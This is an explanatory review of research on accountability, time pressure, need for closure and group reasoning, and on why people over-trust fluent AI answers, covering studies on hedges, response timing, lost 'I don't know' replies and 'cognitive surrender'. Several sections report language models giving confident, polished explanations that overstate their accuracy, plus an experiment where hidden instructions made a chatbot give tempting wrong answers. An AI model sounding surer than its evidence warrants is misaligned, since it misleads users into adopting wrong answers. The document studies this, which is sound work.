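*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People are most likely to become self-critical if they learn that they will have to justify a judgment before they commit to it. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, and believe it cares about accuracy and is more interested in how they reached the judgment than in how it turns out.

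The audience's views matter because people usually want the approval of those they answer to. In a 1985 essay, also called *Accountability*, Tetlock wrote that the easiest way to get it is to move towards the audience's opinion. People who don't know that opinion can't do this, so they have to consider what different critics might say.

The preference for process over outcome makes sense because outcomes depend partly on luck. A doctor who expects blame for any bad result, however sound her reasoning, may choose the treatment that is easiest to defend. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging people by their process, but points out blind spots in that research. One obvious risk is that people will follow an approved procedure even when it doesn't suit the case.

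### When accountability backfires

Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability almost always affects decisions but doesn't always improve them. One reason is conformity. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, attended by staff from several agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Similarly, if the man knows that his sister trusts their cousin, he may decide that the cousin's name is enough justification.

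People who have already taken a position may respond to accountability by defending it. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) cites research in which accountability made people more defensive and more committed to projects they had already spent money on. Hall (2015) adds that other studies have linked accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed evaluations of employees. If the man has already forwarded the message when his sister calls, he may look for reasons why forwarding it was sensible.

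Accountability can also do harm when people have no position to defend and don't know what the audience wants to hear. Tetlock and Boettger showed this with the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant facts weaken a sound judgment. They asked 160 students to predict the grade point average of Robert, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some were told nothing else, while others also read that Robert was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of people had rated each of these facts as useless for predicting grades.

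Half of the students believed that their answers were confidential. The other half expected a recorded interview about how they had formed their impressions. Everyone knew that the average grade was about 3.0 and that they should predict 3.0 if they had no useful information. The table shows how far, on average, their predictions were from 3.0.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
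|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts that support the same prediction | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and facts that support the opposite prediction | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The irrelevant facts moved the predictions of students who were not accountable a little less than halfway back to the average, and those of accountable students more than four-fifths of the way. One explanation of dilution is that people judge how closely Robert resembles a typical good or bad student, and a detail such as his playing tennis weakens the resemblance. The accountable students seem to have tried harder to use such details. One thought Robert's cheerfulness showed that he was superficial, which would mean lower grades, and another thought that someone who played sports must have a lot of energy, which would mean higher ones.

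Accountability made students use more of the information without making them better at judging which of it was useful. The results don't fit the explanation that accountable students just avoided extreme predictions because these are harder to defend. They did not make cautious predictions when they knew only Robert's study hours, and when the extra facts supported the same prediction as his study hours, they went further from the average than the other students.

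A more serious objection is that people normally assume others tell them things for a reason, so it may be sensible to look for meaning in Robert's tennis. Tetlock and Boettger had warned the students that the information might not be useful, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. They found the same pattern in a second task, where students judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. But each group had only about 20 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It may also depend on who is judging. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) notes that in earlier studies of professional auditors, accountability did not change the size of the dilution effect.

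### Accountability against the clock

Accountability gives people a reason to think longer, while a deadline leaves them less time. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) varied both in three experiments with a total of 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers in Israel. They changed how much time people had and how much people expected others to evaluate their judgment and perhaps find it wrong. They proposed that people "freeze" on a judgment when they stop noticing alternatives to it or evidence against it. They expected a deadline to make people freeze sooner and fear of evaluation to keep them looking.

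The first experiment measured the primacy effect in people's impressions of someone. In the second, trainee teachers graded a composition, supposedly by an eighth grader. For some, the author's name was Blumenthal, which suggested an Ashkenazi family with roots in Europe. For others, it was Aboutbul, which suggested a Sephardi family with roots in the Middle East or North Africa. In Israel, Ashkenazi students were stereotyped as academically stronger. Since everyone graded the same composition, any difference in grades between the two names would show the stereotype's influence.

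The third experiment tested *anchoring*, in which people start from a number they have in mind and adjust it too little. Participants judged the probabilities of events like drawing four red marbles in a row from a bag in which four in five are red, putting each marble back before the next draw. The chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, but people tend to start from 80% and not come down far enough. If only one marble in five is red, the chance of drawing at least one red marble in four tries is 100% − 41%, or about 59%, but people tend to start from 20% and not go up far enough.

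Kruglanski (2004) reports in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* that time pressure strengthened the bias in all three experiments, while expecting to be evaluated weakened it. For each of the three biases, people begin with something that comes to mind easily (an early fact, a stereotype or a number) and have to do more work to move away from it.

Kruglanski and Freund also expected time pressure to have a larger effect on people who feared evaluation. Those people would otherwise think for longer, so a deadline cuts off more of their thinking than it does for people who don't mind being wrong and would stop early anyway. If that is right, accountability does less good when people are short of time.

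Tiredness seems to work differently from time pressure. *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* (Webster, Richter and Kruglanski, 1996) compared rested students with students who had just taken a long final exam. The tired students showed a larger primacy effect, but the difference disappeared when students expected to account for their impressions. Perhaps people can make up for tiredness, but not for a lack of time, by trying harder.

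### The need for closure

Kruglanski explains these results with a *need for closure*, the desire for any firm answer to a question rather than confusion or ambiguity. Kruglanski and Webster, in *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), describe it as both a lasting personality trait and a temporary state. People with a strong need for closure "seize" on an early answer to end their uncertainty, then "freeze" on it to keep the uncertainty from returning. Deadlines, noise and tiredness can increase the need because they make it harder to keep thinking. Fear of being wrong can reduce the need.

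In one experiment that Kruglanski describes, people saw close-up photos of parts of ordinary objects, such as a comb, and listed what each object might be. Those told that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions listed fewer possibilities than a control group, while those told that intelligent people recognize objects correctly listed more. People with a strong need for closure also tend to be more confident in their answers, despite having considered fewer alternatives. Kruglanski thinks this is partly because they know of less that might count against their answers.

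A deadline makes people want to finish, but it also stops them from gathering evidence, which alone could explain the effects of time pressure in the 1983 experiments. Donna Webster's work is more informative because she increased the need for closure without a deadline. She asked people to judge a speaker's real opinion from a speech. Some expected to watch a comedy video afterwards, which made the task seem dull, and they showed more correspondence bias than a control group. Others expected a statistics lecture, which made the task seem attractive by comparison, and they showed less.

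People who need closure don't necessarily favour any particular answer. When Webster made the situation the more obvious explanation for what a person had written, people who found the task dull were more willing to settle on it. By contrast, people who want a particular answer may think longer when they dislike the first one. In an experiment by Ditto and Lopez, people who seemed to be testing positive for a fictitious enzyme deficiency took longer to decide that the test was finished than people who seemed to be testing negative.

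Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, repeated the work on first impressions in three more experiments. They varied the need for closure by setting deadlines or asking for a single overall judgment. They varied the fear of error through whether participants expected to be evaluated or how much a mistake might harm the person being judged. All three experiments supported the original result, but two of the three researchers had also run the 1983 study.

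Mark Schaller and colleagues (1995) provide some independent support. They told people that Group A had solved all 5 of its short anagrams and 5 of its 20 long ones, while Group B had solved 15 of its 20 short ones and none of its 5 long ones. Group B had the higher total, but only because it had easier anagrams. People with a strong preference for clear structure, a trait close to need for closure, tended to think Group B was more intelligent, while others tended to correctly choose Group A. In a second study, the trait had less influence on people who expected to justify their judgment to another participant, but only on some measures.

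Newer studies cast doubt on how common the primacy effect is in everyday life. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reports preregistered analyses of how people judged others' actual behaviour. The judges' overall impressions of a person were more closely related to their impressions from later situations than from earlier ones. FORRT's replication database entry *Forming impressions of personality* lists a 2018 study that found a small primacy effect. These studies did not test deadlines or accountability, so they don't directly contradict Kruglanski and Freund. But if first impressions usually have little extra weight, there is less bias for accountability to correct.

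Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on what comes to mind first. In an experiment by Sultan and colleagues, people judging political headlines did not rely more on party loyalty when they had a deadline.

### Judging other people's arguments

An accountable person has to find the weak points in her own reasoning, but people may be better at finding them in someone else's. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. By reasoning they mean consciously considering the reasons for a conclusion. When listeners won't accept a claim on trust, a speaker can try to convince them by showing that it follows from premises they already believe.

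On this *argumentative theory of reasoning*, people mostly look for reasons that support their own side because they need those reasons to persuade someone. A listener who disagrees wants to avoid being misled, but she also loses something if she rejects a good argument, so she should be both demanding and open to persuasion.

The theory also suggests why accountability has such mixed effects. Someone who expects to defend a judgment may look for the truth or for the answer that is easiest to justify. Mercier and Sperber argue that people often do the second, which doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

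*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people judge the same argument more strictly when they think someone else made it. In an online study, 237 people answered five reasoning problems, choosing one of five answers to each and writing an argument for their choice. They then saw each problem again with another person's answer and argument, and could change their own answer.

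On one problem, the researchers switched the answers. A participant saw her own answer and argument presented as someone else's, along with a different answer that she had supposedly given. The supposed answer was correct if her real answer was wrong, and was the most common wrong answer if her real answer was right.

About 53% of people later said they had noticed the switch. Among the others, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones, so the share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

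Some of them may have rejected the argument just to stay loyal to the answer they thought they had given, but loyalty alone would have led them to reject good and bad arguments equally often. People may also have improved because they were seeing the problem a second time. In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer and then wrote an argument, so they had seen each problem twice before they judged the supposed stranger's argument. Of those who missed the switch, 58% rejected their own argument.

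People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the switch, so those who missed it were weaker at these problems than the whole group. They also rejected 41% of their own good arguments, so they were stricter when they thought an argument was a stranger's, but they still made many mistakes. The experiments also changed two things at once, because people believed both that the argument came from someone else and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues think that disagreement is what makes people careful. If so, people will scrutinize someone else's argument only a little more than their own when they already accept its conclusion.

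The status of the person making an argument may matter less than expected. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that people will try harder to understand someone they respect, but that once they understand an argument, they will judge it much the same whoever made it. In an experiment they cite, people rated equally strong arguments about the same whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted.

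The psychologist Jonathan Evans accepts that people often construct arguments for answers they reached intuitively. But in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), he objects that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people came to use it for other purposes too. The finding about rejected arguments doesn't depend on why reasoning evolved, only on people now judging arguments more strictly when they disagree with them.

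### Arguing in groups

If people defend their own answers poorly but judge other people's arguments fairly well, they should do better in discussion than alone. Psychologists have tested this with the *Wason selection task*. People see four cards showing E, T, 6 and 9, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 6, but the correct answer is E and 9, because a vowel behind the 9 would break the rule but nothing behind the 6 could.

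In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave such a task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. A group is more likely to include someone who can solve the task alone, but this explains only part of the difference. If each person has a 9% chance of solving it alone, the chance that at least one member of a group would do so is about 38% for five people (1 − 0.91⁵) and about 43% for six. Even if those members had always convinced the rest of their group, fewer than half of the groups would have succeeded. Some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

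Discussion can also spread a correct answer that only one person has. Trouche and colleagues cite evidence that good arguments persuade people to accept the right answers to the selection task and the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the bat-and-ball problem, one person can show the others that 10 cents gives the wrong total. The others can check the sum themselves, so they don't have to trust her.

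If everyone in a group already agrees on 10 cents, nobody will make that objection, and the members may only give one another more reasons to feel sure. Many questions can't be settled by argument alone. The man and his sister could discuss the cousin's message all evening, but they would still have to ask the city whether it planned to shut off the water.

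## Why does a fluent AI answer raise so few doubts?

The man might ask his cousin or a chatbot, instead of the city, whether the water will really go off at midnight. On the phone, the cousin might pause, say "I think it was midnight", mix up the street name, or admit that he heard it from a neighbour, and any of these would give the man a reason to doubt the message. A chatbot with no better information could return three tidy paragraphs about maintenance work without any of these warning signs.

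A speaker's hesitation tends to signal uncertainty. In Thompson's experiments, for example, people were slower to give answers that felt less right to them. A chatbot's delays have other causes. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines a French government website where the same model took different times to write answers of the same length, partly because its provider was busier on some days. Polished wording is also a weaker sign of accuracy in a chatbot than in a person, since a language model can write smooth sentences whether or not its facts are right.

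Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that people use fluency and confidence as shortcuts for judging whether to believe someone. These shortcuts often work, because people who speak fluently are usually familiar with their subject. But the shortcuts can mislead. In a mock trial that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, jurors found more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. In a later study, people believed a very confident eyewitness more readily than a cautious one who described the same accident. They began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. Chatbot users may get little of that experience, because often nobody tells them which answers were wrong.

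If smoothness keeps people from doubting, visible flaws should make them more careful. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 claims, each with optional advice in one of eight styles. One style contained deliberate absurdities and another was plausible but misleading. People's accuracy improved modestly even with these two, perhaps because noticing bad advice made them examine the claim more closely. But each style was used for a different set of five claims, so differences between the claims may explain some of the results. People may also have improved because they looked at a claim twice.

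### Hedges and long explanations

Readers do pay attention to hedges when an answer contains them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some explanations began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with each increase in stated certainty.

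The models' ordinary explanations were much less helpful. Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in an answer with the probability the model assigned to it, which users normally don't see. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the model assigned the higher probability to the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers were more confident in the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

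Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while a one-line version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers were most confident after the long explanations and least confident after the one-line version. Yet they ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the one-line version, which was not a reliable difference.

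Steyvers and colleagues then selected the trials in which the wording matched the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared with answers to which the model assigned a low probability. In these trials, readers were better at judging which answers were right. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because few of them knew enough to correct the model. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

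These models are now old, and they got only 50% to 63% of the questions right because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. If a model was usually right, readers couldn't overestimate its accuracy by as much, though its rarer mistakes might be no easier to spot.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanation can sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. Developers train models partly on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Alternatively, after writing an answer, a model may continue with whatever text best fits it, much as people find reasons for a choice they have already made.

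### Fast answers and answers that appear all at once

It is less clear that people take speed as a sign of accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slow predictions from algorithms less accurate and relied on them less. People thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so they didn't take slowness as a sign of a better prediction.

With chatbots, a short delay can instead make answers seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which started to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People rated its answers less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). Their trust in the information did not reliably differ. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay,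 43 took it to mean that the AI was thinking.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect of how the text appeared on the screen. On the French website, visitors see answers from two anonymous models side by side and can vote for the better one. From March 2026, the site decided at random whether to answer a repeated question with a stored answer or a new one. Stored answers typically appeared in 0.3 seconds, while new ones appeared gradually over about 4 seconds. For the same question, showing a stored answer instead of a new one lowered a model's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

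The study also included 265 texts that received votes in two versions, one that unfolded on the screen and one that appeared almost at once. The unfolding versions won 57% of their votes and the instant versions won 29%. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect, though the words were identical. Among answers that unfolded, slower ones did no better.

Some of this penalty came from the contrast with an answer still being written alongside. Stored answers also got fewer thumbs-up when both answers appeared at once, but the drop was smaller. The votes don't measure what people believed about particular facts, but people seem to judge an answer's content partly by how it arrives. Most chatbots display text gradually, so users seldom see the instant answers that these voters marked down.

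### Giving up "I don't know"

People who doubt an answer but have no better one can decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

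The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online and a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. If its advice had been good, people who stopped saying "I don't know" might simply have been using it sensibly. Participants did not know which model they were using.

In the first experiment, some participants could send each question to the model. About 10% of these requests failed, so the second experiment used saved answers from the model. In the third, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The fourth reminded participants of these stakes at every question, and in the fifth the AI's answer appeared automatically.

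| Experiment | Stakes | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2 (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
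| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" and gave fewer right answers. In the third experiment without stakes, people without AI gave about 28 right and 55 wrong answers per 100 questions and said "I don't know" to the other 17. Those with AI gave 10 right and 89 wrong answers and said "I don't know" once. Of the 34 extra wrong answers, 16 replaced an "I don't know" and 18 replaced answers that people would otherwise have got right.

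People with AI were also much more confident. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, the average when nothing was at stake was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. With stakes, the averages were 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. By Koriat and Goldsmith's rule for withholding answers, how sure people with AI felt usually justified their decision to answer, but their confidence was badly misplaced. The figures imply an average loss over the six questions of about 38 cents with AI and about 8 cents without it.

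Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people decline to answer more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. They did not find this weakening in any of the three experiments that tested for it. In one of these, Experiment 4, stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, but the difference between these increases was not reliable. Stakes and AI seem to have acted largely independently, and even with stakes, people declined far less often when they had AI.

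Stakes made people somewhat less reliant on the AI. In the fourth experiment, people with stakes asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for people without stakes. In the fifth, people could not avoid the advice, but stakes still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. People with stakes must have rejected the AI's answer more often, though the researchers did not record whether anyone looked up answers elsewhere.

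### What the film questions leave open

The experiments don't show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. In July 2026, the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on the question about Monica's vehicle, a Toyota Aygo, but often got the others right. Someone used to such systems might reasonably expect a good answer. With a reliable model, fewer "I don't know" answers could also mean more right ones. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers to the same extent.

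The experiments also can't show that fluency caused the effect, because they compared AI advice with no advice, but not with hesitant AI answers or confident answers from a person. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. But people may have kept the same threshold and trusted the AI, or felt they had less to lose by answering. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations.

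Counting "I don't know" replies also misses milder doubts. The researchers counted a tentative reply such as "green?" as an answer, so some people may have written down the AI's suggestion while still unsure. This probably doesn't explain most of the results, because people's confidence ratings were high.

### Borrowed confidence

People may become more confident in their own judgment after working with a confident AI. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 where they saw an AI's prediction and its confidence after giving their own, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and 80.4% confident on average. People were right about 64% of the time without its help.

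While people worked with the AI, the confidence they reported before seeing each of its predictions moved closer to the AI's average confidence. It stayed closer when they went back to working alone, though the effect weakened. Their accuracy did not change. Most were already overconfident, and the AI was even more confident, so moving towards it made their confidence less realistic. At first, more accurate people were slightly more confident, but this link had disappeared by the second stage.

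People's confidence moved closer to the AI's, but the shift was smaller when they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. With that feedback, their confidence was no longer reliably closer to the AI's in the final stage than at the beginning. Without it, the shift persisted. It made no reliable difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided alone while they watched.

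Li and colleagues think people imitate the AI's confidence rather than simply becoming surer, because some people who began above its average became less confident. But unusually high confidence tends to fall on a second measurement anyway. Everyone in the experiment also worked with the AI, so it is unknown how their confidence would have changed with practice alone. The final stage took place in the same sitting, so it is also unknown whether borrowed confidence lasts for days. A chatbot's prose may not affect confidence in the same way, since the AI in this experiment displayed a percentage.

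Extra confidence doesn't always make people follow AI more. When the AI acted as an adviser, people whose confidence was less realistic accepted fewer of its predictions, whether correct or wrong. Li and colleagues think inflated confidence made these people stick to their own first answers.

People can also mistake a machine's help for their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, of 246 and 452 people solving logic problems from a law school entrance test. In the first, people with a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison standard but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Koch suggests that people judge their competence by the quality of what they produce, even when much of it comes from the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which searching the internet also led people to overrate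 how well they could explain things.

### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term *Epistemia* for a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". The user feels she has an answer without having judged it. They distinguish this from automation bias, or relying too much on automated aids, which they think applies only to systems that could in principle deserve trust. In their view, a language model only produces likely continuations of text and has no beliefs to test or revise. They therefore argue that Epistemia would remain a problem even if the answers were accurate.

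That last point concerns how people ought to form beliefs, so experiments with wrong answers can't settle it. The claim about users is easier to test, and the evidence supports only part of it. Readers were more confident in longer explanations and thought less of answers that appeared at once, though neither feature showed whether an answer was right. But they also paid attention to hedges, and people with money at stake rejected more bad advice. So people were evaluating the answers, though often by poor criteria. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly attributes such errors to plausible text combined with readers' shortcuts.

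It is also unclear whether Epistemia is a problem with the systems or with their users. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute it to the systems' architecture and say that better models will not remove it. But in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, published in Scientific American, Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. If so, clearer statements of uncertainty or a better understanding of the systems might reduce it.

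The article also describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models' ratings were often similar to people's, but the models' justifications reflected patterns in language more than outside facts or experience. This finding is suggestive, but a model's written justification may not show how it arrived at its rating.

### Can a language model tell when it might be wrong?

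Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that language models "lack metacognition entirely". They argue that models have no internal signal of uncertainty and that a phrase like "I'm not sure" is only more generated text. The results of Steyvers and colleagues count against this, because the models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

More recent studies suggest that models can also use such signals to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers strengthened or suppressed confidence signals inside models, which changed how often the models declined to answer. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that whether a model declined depended more on its internal confidence than on the difficulty of the question, almost as if it declined whenever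 its confidence fell below a fixed level. Among equally difficult questions about population sizes, this confidence signal also helped predict which ones the model answered correctly.

This resembles Koriat and Goldsmith's account of how people withhold answers, and it fits Nelson and Narens's description of monitoring and control. But it doesn't show that a model is aware of its own ignorance. The signal may be a by-product of generating an answer rather than a separate evaluation of it, and the first of these studies set out to investigate that possibility.

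Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that people can refrain from judging, while a language model must always produce an output. But that output can be a refusal to answer or a challenge to the question. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked Claude which animal was on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix*, it replied that the figurehead varied between albums and offered to look up a particular one.

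The evidence on models' stated confidence is less favourable. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) compared 20 leading models on six sets of questions. If models can assess their own knowledge, one that says it can answer a question should be more likely to get it right than one that says it can't. But when Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were harder, and differed mainly in how readily they expressed confidence.

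Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but some models were working out the problem before reporting whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting therefore don't count the mathematics results as evidence that the models could predict whether they would succeed.

These findings are compatible because a model can have a useful internal signal but convey it poorly in its stated confidence. A user who reads "I'm fairly sure" may learn something about how hard the question is for language models in general, but little about whether this model is more likely than another to get it right.

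## Do time pressure and workload make people rely on AI more?

Some experiments have found that time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice, while others have found less reliance or no clear change. Time pressure could increase reliance by leaving people less time to check an answer. If the man asks a chatbot about the water while he is running for a train, he has no time to look for an announcement from the city, so he may simply believe the reply. But time pressure could also reduce reliance, because someone in a hurry has less time to ask an AI anything.

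### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task but stay in charge of the reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the person decides what to calculate. Someone who surrenders lets the AI make the decision and may not notice.

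Shaw and Nave also propose treating AI as a "System 3" that works alongside intuition and deliberation, which many psychologists call Systems 1 and 2. Their experimental results would be the same whether AI is part of a person's thinking, as this idea implies, or just an adviser.

Three preregistered experiments included 1,372 people, counting a small extra online sample. Everyone was given seven problems like the one about the bat and ball. Most could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, in a window on the same screen. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. People could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed their own final answers.

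| Experiment and condition | Correct without AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2, 30-second limit | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half of the problems. People without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including problems on which they didn't consult it.

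The finding that people followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they asked for overstates the AI's influence, because those answers were already tempting. Someone who thought the ball cost 10 cents and then got the same answer from the AI counts as having followed it. The number of right answers lost is a better measure of the harm. Access to an AI that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, although people consulted it on only 53% of those problems. If they did as well as the no-AI group when they didn't consult it, they lost about 27 right answers for every 100 times they consulted it. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

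People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people without it, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not reliably fall when they happened to get more problems that the AI got wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

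Shaw and Nave infer surrender from what people answered, so they can't tell how much anyone scrutinized the advice. A person who checks the AI's reasoning carefully and misses the mistake looks the same as one who copies the answer. (Whether copying it might have been reasonable is a separate question.)

### A 30-second limit

Shaw and Nave expected people to rely more on the AI when they had less time to deliberate. In their second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each problem and 257 had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on six of the seven problems.

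The deadline made people much worse at solving problems alone, but it didn't make them consult the AI more often. They consulted it on 49.9% of problems with the deadline and 53.9% without it. They also didn't follow more of its wrong advice under the deadline (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without it).

Some accounts of this research nevertheless say that time pressure increased cognitive surrender, possibly based on another analysis in the same paper. That analysis pools the three experiments and covers only problems on which people consulted the AI and it was wrong. With the deadline, the odds that people followed the AI, rather than rejecting it and finding the right answer, were about three times as high (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88).

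This happened mainly because people who rejected the AI's wrong advice were less able to find the right answer themselves under the deadline. With the deadline, people rejected the advice and answered correctly about 6% of the time, down from about 18% without it. They rejected the advice but still answered incorrectly about 14% of the time, up from about 6%. The deadline hardly changed how often people followed the wrong advice, which they did about 80% of the time with the deadline and 76% without it.

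The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of time pressure on surrender. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered problems as wrong, so if some people read the AI's reply but ran out of time before typing an answer, the figures may understate how many meant to follow it. That could also explain why people with the deadline followed the AI's *correct* advice less often.

When the chatbot was right, it was more useful to people with a deadline than to people without one. With the deadline, people who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3% of the problems on which it was right, while people working without it solved 32.6%. That is a gain of 39 percentage points, compared with 33 points when there was no time limit. When the chatbot was wrong, these frequent users solved only 12.1% with the deadline and 20.4% without it. That was about 21 points lower than people working without AI when there was a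 deadline, and 27 points lower when there wasn't. The loss may have been smaller with the deadline because people in a hurry solved fewer problems even without AI. These comparisons are rough because people chose how often to consult the chatbot.

### Incentives and feedback

To encourage checking, the third experiment gave some of its 450 participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong advice, while people without incentives or feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong and were not just trusting the AI less.

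Access to a wrong AI still made people much less accurate. People with incentives and feedback solved 64.2% of problems without AI but only 45.5% when a wrong AI was available, a loss of about 19 points. The other group solved 42.4% without AI and 30.7% with a wrong one, a loss of about 12 points. People with incentives and feedback lost more, even though they rejected bad advice twice as often, because they reasoned better on their own and so had more right answers to lose.

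The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The money may have made them try harder, and they may have learned from the feedback that this AI was often wrong. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, money alone also seemed to make people reject more bad advice.

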